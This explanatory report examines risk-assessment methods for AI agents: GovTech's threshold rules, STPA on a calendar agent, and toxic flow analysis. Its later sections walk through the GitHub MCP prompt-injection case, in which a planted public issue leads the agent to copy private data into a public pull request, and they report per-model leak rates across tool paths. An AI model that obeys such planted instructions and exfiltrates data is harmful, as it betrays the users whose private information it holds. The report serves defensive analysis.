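GovTech's website gives three other rules as examples. The "conservative" rule keeps risks that score at least 3 on both scales, plus any risk with an impact of 4 or 5. The "moderate" rule requires at least 3 on both. The "aggressive" rule requires an impact of at least 4 and a likelihood of at least 3, but also keeps any risk with an impact of 5. The table applies all four rules to the same scores, and its last row applies them to the 27 different risks in the Researcher's assessment.

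| Impact and likelihood | Researcher's rule | Conservative | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 3 | Drop | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| 3 and 4 | Keep | Keep | Keep | Drop |
| 5 and 2 | Drop | Keep | Drop | Keep |
| 4 and 2 | Drop | Keep | Drop | Drop |
| Score pairs kept, out of 25 | 6 | 13 | 9 | 8 |
| Researcher's risks kept | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 |

All three website rules keep the risk scored 5 and 3, so GovTech's current guidance avoids the paper's worst case. The rules' labels can still be misleading, because a start-up using the "aggressive" rule keeps a catastrophic but unlikely risk that a company using the "moderate" rule drops. The paper describes the Vibe Coder's thresholds as more conservative, but they are the same as the website's "moderate" rule.

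For the Researcher, the choice of threshold rule hardly matters. The assessors gave 17 of the 18 dropped risks a likelihood of 1 or 2, so these would fail most thresholds. Their exclusion therefore depends mainly on the scores, and a reviewer should examine the reasons for those scores before debating the threshold. However, the Researcher is only one imaginary agent with modest powers, and the rule would matter more for an agent with more risks near the middle of the scales.

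### Comparing registers with different thresholds

Because each organisation sets its own threshold, the length of a register partly reflects how much risk its owner accepts. Two companies could run the same agent, agree on every risk's scores and still publish different lists. A customer who sees only the final lists might think the company with fewer entries has the safer agent.

Publishing the dropped risks and their scores would largely solve this, because the customer could apply one threshold to both registers. The customer would still need to compare the scores carefully, because GovTech advises organisations to adapt the scales to their own circumstances. A loss of $50,000 might score 4 at a small wholesaler and 2 at a bank.

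Risk appetite is also an awkward basis for excluding harms to other people. The wholesaler can reasonably decide how much of its own money to put at risk. But if the agent exposes a supplier's confidential prices, much of the harm falls on the supplier, who did not help choose the threshold. GovTech's impact scale includes harm to people, but the organisation running the agent sets the threshold.

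Khoo and colleagues accept these problems for a practical reason: a threshold limits the number of risks that developers must manage, so a simple agent doesn't need the same effort as a powerful one. GovTech also recommends testing the threshold on two or three varied systems and changing it if it misses critical risks. Reviewers would need to read the rows that the threshold removed to notice a missed risk, which is a good reason to keep those rows.

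### Requiring published support

The preference for risks with published support narrows the register before anyone scores it. Khoo and colleagues call such support one helpful criterion, but GovTech is firmer on its website, where it tells organisations to use discretion and "retain only risks supported by academic research or industry case studies". This filter is useful because combining elements, failure modes and hazards produces many implausible risks, and developers are more likely to take a risk seriously if it comes with a real example.

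The filter conflicts with other advice on the same website. GovTech Singapore's *For AI Developers* encourages teams to look beyond the list by imagining the worst that could happen if a capability fails or someone misuses it. A team that follows this advice may find a serious hazard that nobody has written about, and the guidance is unclear on whether the team may keep it in its register. One solution would be to require published support for hazards in the organisation's shared register but not for those in a particular agent's register.

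A lack of evidence can also count against a risk twice, first by keeping it out of the register and then by lowering its likelihood score. On the website's scale, a likelihood of 4 describes something already observed in comparable systems, so a new kind of failure may score below the Researcher's minimum even if it is in the register. The assessors gave copyrighted content a likelihood of 2 partly because nobody had demonstrated the problem for this kind of agent. But they gave controversial content a 4 without systematic evidence, because a user could easily make the agent produce it.

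### Risks from combined capabilities

Khoo and colleagues classify harms that need two capabilities as a common kind of residual risk. They point out that residual risks are hard to put in a general list because they depend heavily on the details of each agent. Thirteen capabilities form 78 pairs and 286 groups of three, so even one row per pair would make the register much longer.

Teams look for residual risks last, after the threshold has already removed some of the risks that could combine to form them. Suppose the wholesaler uses the Researcher's minimums of 3 and 4. It scores the exposure of contract data at 4 and 2, because the agent can't send email, and prompt injection through websites at 2 and 5, because the web tool only reads pages. The threshold drops both. But a malicious page could instruct the agent to look up a contract and put its prices in the next web address it requests.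 If the team scored this as a single risk, it might get 4 and 4 and pass the threshold.

Calling this a residual risk is also misleading, because a residual risk is normally what remains after someone has identified and treated a risk, and nobody has yet identified this combination. The framework would handle it better if teams looked for harmful combinations before applying the threshold.

GovTech provides no standard template for residual risks because they depend on how an organisation uses the agent. Its third example, the Agentic Fact Checker, shows how a team might approach them. GovTech staff developed this system, which uses six agents to break down a text, search the web and an internal knowledge base, and judge whether each claim is true. A threshold of 3 for each score reduces 35 risks to six. The team then names three residual risks: sophisticated prompt injection, false information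 that spreads through later steps, and unreliable sources.

The team had already dropped a closely related risk. In its first assessment, it gave early mistakes that spread through the agents an impact score of 3 and a likelihood score of 2, partly because the agents could check each other's work. In its residual assessment, it warned that such checks may not always catch false reasoning. A later step therefore recovered a risk that the threshold had removed, which could be seen as a success, but this also suggests the original likelihood score was too low.

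None of the three residual risks involves web search and the internal knowledge base together. The team scores the exposure of sensitive data at 1 and 1 because fact-checking databases typically contain public information. That reason is sound, but the score would need to change if someone added confidential documents.

### Singapore's framework for agentic AI

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes Singapore's digital industries, also published broader guidance in January, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA updated it on 20 May with industry feedback and case studies, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA Updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

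The January version lists factors that organisations should consider and, unlike ARC, has no cut-off score for removing risks automatically. Five factors affect impact: the agent's field of use, its access to sensitive data, its access to external systems, the scope of its actions and whether people can reverse them. Three affect likelihood: the agent's autonomy, the complexity of its task and, again, its access to external systems. The list is explicitly not exhaustive. An organisation must decide whether it can tolerate the remaining risk.

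Khoo and colleagues suggest scoring impact by the field, the use, the sensitivity of the data and the importance of the system. Reversibility is a useful addition to these criteria. The wholesaler would need to apply it to the whole chain of events, because a clerk can easily restore a supplier's old bank details but may not be able to recover a payment that has already gone to a fraudster.

IMDA also recommends taint tracing, which maps how untrusted data can move through an agent's workflows. For the wholesaler, this would mean following a stranger's email from the mailbox to every tool its contents could influence. Khoo and colleagues consider frameworks based on this kind of threat modelling to be highly complex, especially for developers without security training. But taint tracing can reveal paths between capabilities that ARC leaves until its residual assessment. An organisation could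 therefore use ARC for its general list and reserve tracing for agents that combine untrusted content with private data or powerful tools.

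## A calendar agent analysed with STPA

GovTech's framework leaves harm from combined capabilities until the end of an assessment. Analysts who use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) look for such harm from the start. They list the outcomes that nobody involved would accept, then work back to the commands that could cause them. Nancy Leveson of MIT began developing the method in 2004, and engineers now use it in aviation, car manufacturing, rail and defence.

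STPA assumes that a system can cause harm even when every part works. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a day when rental cars brought Washington state's car ferries to a standstill. A rental company had fitted its cars with a security device that disabled them if they moved while the engine was off. The ferries and the devices all worked as designed, but the parked cars moved with the ferries, so the devices disabled them and nobody could drive them off at the other end.

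### The four steps of STPA

The first step is to define losses and hazards. A loss is harm that stakeholders consider unacceptable, to something they value, such as a life, a vehicle or a secret. A hazard in STPA is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if conditions around the system are bad enough. For example, a release of radioactive material is a hazard, and the wind may determine whether anyone dies. This definition is narrower than the usual one, because it excludes a failed brake, which is a possible cause of a hazard, and an aircraft in flight, which is a normal state. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards, because gaps are harder to see in a long list. They also tell analysts to document any losses they deliberately exclude.

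Next, the analysts draw a control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands, what those commands act on and what information comes back. A controller can be a person, a program or an AI agent. The analysts also note what information each controller needs about the thing it controls, since incorrect information can lead to a dangerous command. Drawing the diagram sometimes exposes a flaw immediately, such as a controller that never receives the information it needs to choose safely.

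In the third step, the analysts take each command and look for situations in which it would be unsafe. There are four types of unsafe control action:

- The controller does not give a command that the situation requires.
- The controller gives a command that causes a hazard.
- The controller gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The command stops too soon or lasts too long, which applies only to continuous commands such as braking.

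Leveson and Thomas call these four categories provably complete. Their claim covers the types of error, but analysts still have to think of the situations in which those errors occur. They also won't check any command that is missing from the diagram.

The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe command might happen or why a safe one might not take effect. This step relies most on the analyst's imagination. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal version, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to let reviewers find gaps in a set of scenarios.

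Analysts link every unsafe command to a hazard and every hazard to a loss. An unsafe command that matches no hazard suggests that one is missing from the list of hazards. Unlike the assessors in GovTech's Researcher example, analysts also list unsafe commands that existing safeguards should prevent.

### Starting from failing components

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the other direction, starting from a system's components. The analyst asks how each might fail, why, and with what effect. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) applied FMEA to a system that brakes a car to avoid collisions. They scored each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, then multiplied the scores. A failure to switch from automatic to manual braking scored 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 out of a possible 125.

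An FMEA of the rental company's security device would probably have covered a device that failed to stop a thief, but it could easily have missed the ferry, because in that case the device did not fail. However, some versions of FMEA for software treat incorrect behaviour as a failure, so an analyst could write "the model puts private information in an email" as a failure mode. But a list of components would not give the analyst much help in thinking of that example.

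In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a paper from the security company Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) objects to using FMEA and fault trees for AI. A fault tree starts from a known failure and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it. Both methods came from hardware, where parts fail at random and engineers can measure how often. Software failures are systematic. They come from the design and recur until someone changes it, so measuring random failures won't reveal them.

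This objection mostly doesn't apply to STPA, which Khlaaf names among the techniques needed to analyse behaviour that emerges when parts of a system interact. But two of Khlaaf's other warnings do apply. The first is that AI models fail in new and unpredictable ways, so assessors struggle to quantify a hazard and decide how much risk is tolerable. The second is that engineers can't yet apply to AI models many of the techniques that build confidence in ordinary software, such as formal verification. An STPA can therefore produce a sensible requirement that nobody can show the model will meet.

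### A leak without an attacker

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, try to avoid this second problem by enforcing requirements outside the model. Their example is an agent that resolves conflicts in a user's calendar, with tools for listing events, updating an event and sending an email.

The user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease from noon to 1 pm the next day. The agent finds a work meeting with Bob at the same time and offers to move it to 3 pm. The user agrees, so the agent moves the meeting and sends a notification email that reveals the medical appointment to colleagues. No attacker was involved, and all three tools worked as intended. The user had approved the new time but not the wording of the email.

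Doshi and colleagues adapt STPA to find such problems before they happen. They identify the people the agent affects, directly or indirectly, ask what each values, and define a loss for each value. They then look for behaviour that could cause those losses, decide which losses are important enough to address, and write requirements. Finally, they turn the requirements into specifications that software can check.

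| | User | Other people at the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Privacy | Timely communication |
| Loss | Private information leaks | Updates arrive late |
| Requirement | REQ1: Notification emails contain only essential event details, and no private information unless the user authorises it | REQ2: After updating an event, the agent promptly notifies all other attendees |
| Specification | SPEC1: Event details are private to non-attendees, information derived from them is at least as private, and no email may contain data private to its recipient | SPEC2: One email to every attendee must directly follow each update |

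Software can't easily determine whether a detail is "essential" or a notice "prompt", but it can check the order of tool calls and the labels on data. Including the other attendees also rules out an agent that protects the user's privacy by never sending email, because they would then turn up at the wrong time.

The published example goes from losses to requirements without a control structure or a table of unsafe commands. The table below is an invented illustration of what listing unsafe commands might add.

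| Type of unsafe command | Update an event | Send an email |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Two events stay in the same slot | Attendees don't hear about the new time |
| Given | The agent moves a meeting with a fixed deadline | Bob learns about the medical appointment |
| Wrong time or order | The agent moves the meeting before the user agrees | The notice arrives after the original start time |
| Wrong duration | Not applicable, as each update is a single action | Not applicable to one email, but a batch could stop halfway through the attendees |

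The first column lists hazards that REQ1 and REQ2 do not prevent. Doshi and colleagues mention that the agent could move a high-priority meeting or overwrite a critical event, but their two requirements cover only what happens to information. They intend the example as a demonstration, so the omission is minor. In a real register, each of these hazards would need its own row or a recorded exclusion. The register would also need to record why some losses are "important enough" and others are not, because that decision applies a relevance threshold without any scores.

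The leak could have several causes. The model may not recognise that a title is sensitive, especially if it contains only a doctor's name. The agent may have instructions to explain every change politely. It may also have no way to learn what this user considers private. Even a harmless email could cause a leak after the agent sends it, for example if "Bob" is an address that a whole team reads. Each cause needs a different remedy, and a register that recorded only "private data in emails" would not help anyone choose one.

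### Labels and rules outside the model

One possible safeguard is a second language model that checks outgoing emails for private details. Doshi and colleagues object that it might miss the sensitive meaning of an event title or block a harmless message. Someone would also have to anticipate the problem to add the check. They prefer information-flow control, an older security technique that labels data and uses the labels to restrict where the data can go.

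The agent's software needs labels before it can apply any rule. MCP's notes about tools are optional and untrusted, so Doshi and colleagues propose making labels compulsory. Servers would have to label what each tool can do, whether data is confidential and whether an output is verified or untrusted. The labels could also record uncertainty, so a server could return "unsure" for whether an event title contains personal information.

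A separate program would then intercept every tool call and apply four kinds of rule. A blocklist stops unacceptable calls, such as an email containing data its recipient shouldn't see. A "mustlist" requires certain calls, such as sending the notices after an update. An allowlist lets safe calls proceed without asking the user. The fourth kind sends ambiguous or high-stakes calls to the user for confirmation. Because the agent can't bypass this program, the rules hold even if the model makes a mistake or follows an attacker's instructions.

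Writing good rules is still difficult. The paper suggests that a cautious developer could block emails after the agent has listed events. If the block applied at any later point, the agent could hardly ever notify anyone, because it normally has to list events to find a conflict. If it applied only to the very next call, it would not stop the leak, because the update comes between the listing and the email. Another of the paper's suggestions, hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes the email, works better here because the model can't reveal appointments it can't see.

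### What the Alloy check proves

Doshi and colleagues tested their rules on a formal model written in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. The model contains the steps an agent takes, its tools, and messages labelled for confidentiality and integrity. It defines a leak as a state in which private data reaches a tool that isn't authorised to receive it. The Alloy Analyzer then searches every possible sequence of steps, up to a set limit, for a leak.

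The program quickly found leaks without the rules, including private data in an external email, and found none with them. It also confirmed that useful sequences remained possible, such as creating an event, rescheduling it and emailing the participants. This matters because a system that blocked everything would also have no leaks.

The check proves that the modelled rules prevent the modelled leak in every sequence within the limit. This is much stronger than testing an agent on a few hundred conversations. But the paper gives no figure for the limit, and a longer sequence could still contain a leak. For example, a search that stopped at ten steps would not catch a rule that failed only after the eleventh email.

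The proof also depends on accurate labels. If the calendar server labels the medical appointment "public", the rules let it through without contradicting the Alloy result. Requiring labels does not make them accurate. Doshi and colleagues think companies can probably trust labels on their own tools but would need trusted vendors or certification for other tools.

It is harder to know what a model's text is derived from. Suppose the model reads the appointment's title and writes in an email that the user "has a health matter to deal with". The email reveals private information without using any words from the title. The safest approach is to treat everything the model writes after reading private data as private. Since the agent reads the calendar before it writes to anyone, nearly every email could then need the user's approval. Other researchers have tried to track which data actually influenced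 an output, but Doshi and colleagues warn that labels inferred in this way can be unreliable.

SPEC1 and SPEC2 can conflict. The agent chose 3 pm because of a private appointment, so the new time is derived from private information. Read strictly, SPEC1 forbids the agent from telling Bob the time, but SPEC2 requires it to. The Alloy model avoids this by barring only "unrelated" private information from emails, unless the user releases it, though someone still has to decide what counts as unrelated.

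Finally, in the model, a user's confirmation is enough to make a disclosure acceptable. A tired user who approves every request would meet that condition, and Doshi and colleagues warn that people stop paying attention when they see too many requests. They plan to build the program that intercepts calls and then measure its effects on real tools, including how many risky interactions it covers and how often it interrupts users.

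The check is therefore good evidence for one row of a register, provided the row states these conditions. It is not evidence that the register is complete, because the Alloy Analyzer can search only for the kinds of harm that someone has defined, and those definitions came from the earlier list of losses.

### Searching for hazards in more general systems

A calendar agent has a narrow job, so its losses are fairly easy to list. Doshi and colleagues chose a narrow agent for this reason. Khlaaf similarly argues that nobody can assess a general model's risks without first defining where and how people will use it. Other researchers have nevertheless tried to make hazard identification more systematic for the most capable AI systems.

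*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies STPA to the safeguards around an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Mylius notes that developers mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts in their frontier safety frameworks but describe no systematic way to identify hazards. Without one, Mylius argues, nobody can be highly confident that the search found every significant hazard.

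The greatest advantage of STPA for agents may be its record, which would be much easier to update than notes from a workshop. When a developer adds a tool, the control structure shows which commands are new, and the links to hazards show which ones need to be reviewed again.

Mylius addresses the possible concern that STPA takes too long by citing a pilot at Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a service. Finding those defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, but the judgement was made in hindsight and concerns one company's service reliability. Mylius also suggests saving time by following up only the unsafe commands that lead to a priority loss. A team that does this should record the other losses as out of scope, or readers may assume that it analysed them too.

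Mylius recommends that AI companies assign one or two people to an STPA pilot, compare their results with the hazards that existing methods found, and track the cost. This comparison would be more useful than another demonstration because it would show whether STPA finds hazards that a company's experts missed.

Wisakanto and colleagues adapt probabilistic risk assessment, a method from the nuclear and aerospace industries, and put breadth ahead of depth. They use a taxonomy to sample the ways AI could cause harm rather than trying to list them all. The taxonomy has four main categories: the system's capabilities, its knowledge, the actions its surroundings allow, and the parts of society it could affect. Five levels lead from these categories down to individual hazards. The lowest two levels contain only examples, and assessors must add hazards that fit their own system.

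Three exercises help assessors do this. In the first, bottleneck analysis, they imagine one characteristic at its highest plausible level while the others stay the same. For the calendar agent, they might ask what could happen if it could email anyone in the company. In the second, they consider harm from competence as well as incompetence. The calendar leak involves both, because the agent solved the scheduling problem well but didn't understand what the user would want to hide. In the third, they look for characteristics that make each other more dangerous.

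Assessors then trace how each hazard could lead to harm and estimate severity and likelihood in broad bands. They record their assumptions and uncertainties, and a workbook combines the estimates into a report card. The taxonomy could prompt a team to consider effects on society that a diagram of one agent would leave out. STPA seems better at finding specific unsafe sequences of tool calls. A team with time for both could use the taxonomy to extend its list of losses before drawing the control structure.

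### Using AI to do the analysis

STPA produces long tables, and language models can help to fill them in. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that creates an empty slot for each of the four types of unsafe control action under every command. The language model must fill each slot with either an unsafe command or a reason why the type does not apply. This is a good design for any register because it prevents unexplained omissions within the table.

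The completeness "by construction" that Tetteh and colleagues claim for the tool's output applies only to the table. The model writes the losses, hazards and control structure freely. If it leaves out a controller, the tool creates no slots for that controller's commands, and the finished table doesn't show the omission. Across models from five vendors, the tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system, so a long table could reflect the choice of model or system rather than a more thorough search.

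The researchers then used STPA on the tool itself. The hazards included a model call that nobody logged, a report sent out with unresolved errors, and a system description that an attacker had altered to steer the analysis. From these they derived eight principles for governing such tools, in addition to 21 for the analysis that the tool writes. When a pair of advanced Claude models analysed the tool's design, their output covered all eight governance principles and 18 of the other 21. A weaker pair covered three of the eight and 12 of the 21.

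These scores are less impressive than they look, because the tool's instructions already contained the principles and software counted a principle as covered if certain patterns of words appeared in the text. However, a version of the tool without any principles in its instructions raised the most hazards of this kind, so the models were not simply repeating their instructions. The difference between the two pairs still suggests that an organisation that switches to a cheaper model for its hazard analysis may get a table with the same layout but far fewer of the important hazards.

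### Comparing how many hazards each method finds

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes that those methods found and many more, at a much lower cost. Leveson developed STPA and both authors teach it, so independent comparisons are valuable. Two such comparisons support the claim only in part.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, divided 21 students into three groups. Each group used STPA, FMEA and fault trees once, each on a different system (a train door, a car's anti-lock brakes or an aircraft's collision warning system). The researchers counted software safety requirements, which state what software must do to avoid a hazard, rather than the hazards themselves.

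| Method | Mean recall | Mean coverage of requirement types | Mean time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 0.443 | 0.70 | 116 |
| FMEA | 0.326 | 0.60 | 94 |
| Fault trees | 0.231 | 0.30 | 88 |

Students using STPA found the most requirements and the widest range, but they also took the longest. "Recall" here means a method's count divided by the total from all methods. The three figures add up to exactly 1, which suggests that the researchers counted a requirement again each time another method found it. If they had removed duplicates from the total, any overlap between methods would have pushed the sum above 1. Each figure is therefore a method's share of the students' combined output, so STPA's result does not mean that it found 44% of the requirements that exist. Each average also depends on only three lists, from students with little experience of safety analysis.

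Sulaman and colleagues counted the hazards that STPA and FMEA each found in a car's collision avoidance system. One researcher had applied STPA for an earlier study, and another applied FMEA. STPA found 22 hazards and FMEA found 21, with 13 in common, for a total of 30 different hazards. The researchers called the results similar and estimated that the two methods took about the same time.

The STPA found nine hazards that the FMEA missed, and the FMEA found eight that the STPA missed, which contradicts the handbook's claim. Each method had only one analyst, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the methods and how much to the analysts. Neither experiment involved language models, so the results may not carry over to agents. The results still support using two methods if an organisation has the resources, because either one alone would have missed more than a quarter of the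 hazards that the two found together.

### Estimating what two teams both missed

The overlap between two lists can also give a rough estimate of how many hazards are missing from both. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. They catch, mark and release some animals, then count how many in a second catch have marks. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Two teams analyse the same agent separately. One finds 30 hazards, the other finds 24, and 18 appear on both lists. The second team found 18 of the first team's 30 hazards, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the hazards, its 24 must be 60% of the total, which is 40. In general, if the teams find *n*₁ and *n*₂ hazards with *m* in common, the estimated total is

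*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 30 × 24 / 18 = 40

The teams found 36 different hazards between them, so the estimate is that both missed four.

This works only if the teams search independently and each hazard is about equally easy to find. Teams that share a checklist break both conditions. Suppose the agent has 60 hazards, but the checklist can reveal only 40 of them. The first team finds 30 of the 40, the second finds 24, and they again have 18 in common. The estimate is still 40, so the teams appear to have missed four hazards when they actually missed 24, because the formula has estimated only how many hazards the checklist can reveal. If the checklist covered only attacks, for instance, both teams could miss the calendar leak, and their close agreement would make the register look nearly complete.

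The same problem affects teams with the same training, and probably also two runs of the same AI model. An organisation would get a more useful estimate from teams with different backgrounds who write their lists before seeing each other's work or any public list. But very different teams can cause the opposite error. If one looked mainly for broken components and the other mainly for unsafe interactions, their lists would share few hazards and the estimate would be too high.

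Sulaman and colleagues did not make this calculation, but their counts are enough to do it. The result is 21 × 22 / 13, or about 36 hazards, compared with the 30 they found. The estimate is sensitive to how people match the two lists. The first reviewer found 12 hazards in common, and a second reviewer added the thirteenth. With 12, the estimate rises to between 38 and 39. Matching was difficult partly because some STPA hazards were broader than the FMEA hazards, and two of them each corresponded to two FMEA hazards.

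Automated matching can produce much larger errors. An early version of Tetteh and colleagues' tool compared lists by identifier, so it reported total disagreement between models that had only used different names for the same controllers. With no matches, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate, so a person should check the matches before anyone relies on the result.

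## The GitHub data leak and the search for harmful tool combinations

A team can examine each of an agent's tools, find nothing wrong, and still miss a hazard that arises only when the agent uses several in a row. In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated such a hazard with GitHub's official MCP server, which lets an agent work on software projects stored on GitHub.

### How the leak worked

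GitHub keeps each project in a repository, which can be public or private. Anyone can report a problem with a public project by opening an "issue". A "pull request" proposes a change, and anyone can read a public project's pull requests.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack with four steps:

1. The attacker opens an issue in the user's public repository and includes instructions for the agent.
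2. The user asks the agent to look at the open issues.
3. The agent reads the planted issue, follows the instructions and collects data from the user's private repositories.
4. The agent puts this data in a pull request in the public repository, where the attacker can read it.

The researchers used a demonstration account and reported no real theft. The agent published the names of private repositories, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America. It ran on Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model with extensive safety training.

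Every tool worked as intended, and heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* also reports that the demonstration did not exploit a bug in the server. The agent could open private repositories because it worked through the user's own account. Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by changing the server alone. According to Willison (2025), such an attack requires access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these would have prevented the leak.

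Claude Desktop, the application used in the demonstration, asks the user to approve each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "always allow" and stop watching. Even an attentive user might have approved the first few calls, because reading issues and opening one's own files are routine. Only the pull request would have shown that private data was about to become public.

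Invariant Labs suggests a rule that lets an agent use only one repository per session. This would have prevented the leak, which required access to both a private and a public repository. It would also block legitimate work across two projects, and it would not protect private data from other sources, such as a mailbox, because it covers only repositories.

In August 2025, GitHub (2025) added a safeguard that scans tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access keys and blocks any call that contains one, although most users can override the block. This removes one common way to steal credentials, but it probably would not have stopped the demonstration, because a salary or a plan to move abroad doesn't look like an access key.

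### A register with one row per tool

Suppose the user's company had kept a register that considered data leakage separately for each tool. It might have contained these invented entries:

| Tool | Entry for data leakage |
|---|---|
| Read issues | Not applicable: the issues are already public |
| Read private repositories | Not applicable: the tool returns files only to the account that owns them |
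| Open pull requests | Not applicable: the tool cannot read private files |

All three reasons are true, so checking these three tools one at a time would only confirm the entries. The wholesaler's entry on data leakage, by contrast, was based on a factual mistake that a careful check of the web tool would have exposed.

The register has no row for an indirect tool-mediated path, a route to harm that depends on two or more tool calls or on content a tool returns, and that can't be found by examining any single tool. The row could read, "Text in a public issue leads the agent to copy private files into a public pull request." Someone at the company that runs the agent should own this row, because that company decided to let one agent read public issues, read private files and write to public pull requests.

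A public list might not have helped. OWASP's Top 10 for agents lists the GitHub case under ASI04, which covers poisoned or fake tools, servers and models. A team could rule out ASI04 after confirming that its GitHub server was genuine, but the attack works with a genuine server. The case fits ASI01 better, because text from a stranger redirected the agent.

### How to search for paths

An agent can combine its tools in any way, so Invariant Labs (2025) argues that a security review must consider every possible set of tools. Twenty tools form more than a million sets. The company's method, toxic flow analysis, makes the search manageable by labelling each tool according to what an attacker could use it for. A team can follow the same approach in five steps:

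1. List every tool on every connected server, with its version.
2. Label the tools that can take in outside content, read private data or send data out. Some tools need more than one label.
3. Connect one tool to another if the output of the first can influence the input of the second.
4. List every path that starts with outside content, passes through private data and ends with a tool that sends data out.
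5. Test each path with harmless marker data and record whether the data gets out.

The labels let the team rule out most tool sequences before testing anything. Twenty tools give 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ordered sequences of three different tools. If six tools take in outside content, five others read private data and another four send data out, only 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 of these sequences, less than 2%, are candidate paths.

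The third step usually removes few paths, because almost any tool in an agent can influence any other. The model reads the output of every tool and writes the input for the next, whereas in ordinary software a programmer decides which function receives which data. A team can safely delete a connection if something outside the model blocks it, such as the data labels proposed for the calendar agent. Deleting a connection because two tools use different formats is riskier, since the model can easily turn a spreadsheet into an email.

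All 120 paths in this example end at one of four sending tools, so the team could write four rows instead of 120, one for each tool with the paths that lead to it. A reliable control on those four tools would cover every path.

Invariant Labs released a preview of its method in MCP-scan, a program that examines the servers on a user's computer. The announcement gives no error rates, and the company sells security products for agents. The method is simple enough for a team to carry out in a spreadsheet.

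### The MCP-SEC census

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, applied this kind of labelling to 12,230 tools on 1,360 public MCP servers. Their system, MCP-SEC, collected the servers from three directories and included only those packaged to run directly.

A language model used each tool's description and expected inputs to identify which of the three abilities the tool had. Three reviewers checked the results and settled disagreements by majority vote. At this stage, 5,666 tools, or 46%, seemed to have at least one of the abilities.

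The researchers then tested these tools in Cursor, a coding application. They asked its agent to use each tool by name and, where possible, planted fake secrets to see whether the tool could read or send them. A language model assessed the logs, and three reviewers checked its decisions. The tests confirmed at least one ability in 1,062 tools (8.7%) across 370 servers (27.2%).

| Confirmed ability | Tools | Servers |
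|---|---|---|
| Takes in outside content | 487 | 128 |
| Reads private data | 406 | 155 |
| Sends data out | 190 | 96 |
| All three | 2 | 2 |

The reviewers accepted 85.5% of the labels the model assigned from descriptions, and the model had assigned 98.0% of the labels they considered correct. For labels assigned from logs, the figures were 95.1% and 98.8%. All four figures may be too high, because the reviewers saw the model's answers and reasoning before deciding.

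The share of confirmed tools may be too low. More than four-fifths of the tools that looked risky from their descriptions were not confirmed in the practical test. Some probably couldn't do what their descriptions suggested, but the researchers couldn't set up others. About 30% of the servers needed accounts that were hard to obtain, some needed complicated software, and several didn't run reliably. A risk register should list tools with these problems as "not tested" rather than "not applicable".

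The labels may also contain the wholesaler's mistake about web addresses. Only six of the 487 tools labeled as taking in outside content are also labeled as sending data out. Many of the 487 may be limited to one trusted site, but a general web-fetching tool needs both labels. The paper has at least one other inconsistency. It describes the tools on a Hacker News server as taking in content, but its table lists all nine risky ones as sending data out.

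### Usable tools and unsafe deployments

Apart from the few tools that combine abilities, each of the 1,062 tools supplies only one part of an attack path, so the census does not show that 27.2% of companies using MCP are unsafe. For example, a company that connects only a server for reading web pages gives an attacker no way to reach private data with it.

The number of connected servers makes a large difference. If companies chose servers at random from the census, about 1% of those with three servers would have all three abilities, based on the paper's counts, compared with about 21% of those with ten and 60% of those with twenty. Real companies don't choose at random, and servers for email, files and web pages are a natural combination in an office. The true share could be well above or below these figures, even before considering permissions and human approval.

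Zhao and colleagues also tested ten complete paths, using Cursor in a mode that ran tools without asking the user. Each path was tried ten times. Nine leaked data at least once, and the attack succeeded in 36 of the 100 attempts overall. The most successful path, which fetched a web page, read a local file and sent an email, leaked data in eight of its ten attempts. The path that never worked combined reading a web page, looking up work plans and creating a folder for a music collection. The researchers suspect that the agent had little reason to use such unrelated tools together.

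The choice of model mattered even more. On the path from web page to file to email, DeepSeek-R1 leaked data in 45 of 60 attempts and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 53 of 75. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet leaked none in 75 attempts each. This is encouraging, but the researchers tried only three wordings, and an attacker can keep trying new ones. Even if every attempt were independent, 75 without a leak would be compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 4%. A register that excludes a path because a model didn't leak data in testing should name that model, so that switching to another reopens the entry.

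### Flaws inside a single server

The GitHub leak would be possible even if the server's code were correct. Other hazards come from mistakes in a server's code. For example, one text-editing server inserted a file path into a system command without checking it properly, so a malicious path could have made the server run an attacker's commands. The server's developer can fix such a flaw for all its users, but nobody can do the same for a harmful combination of tools across several servers, because the combination depends on which servers each user has connected.

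*Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) describes MCP-BiFlow, a system that looks for these mistakes by reading a server's source code. It finds the code behind each tool, then traces data from the tool's inputs to dangerous operations, such as running a command, and from outside or sensitive sources to the output that the model will read. The system uses a language model only for unclear cases, such as whether a check in the code blocks an attack.

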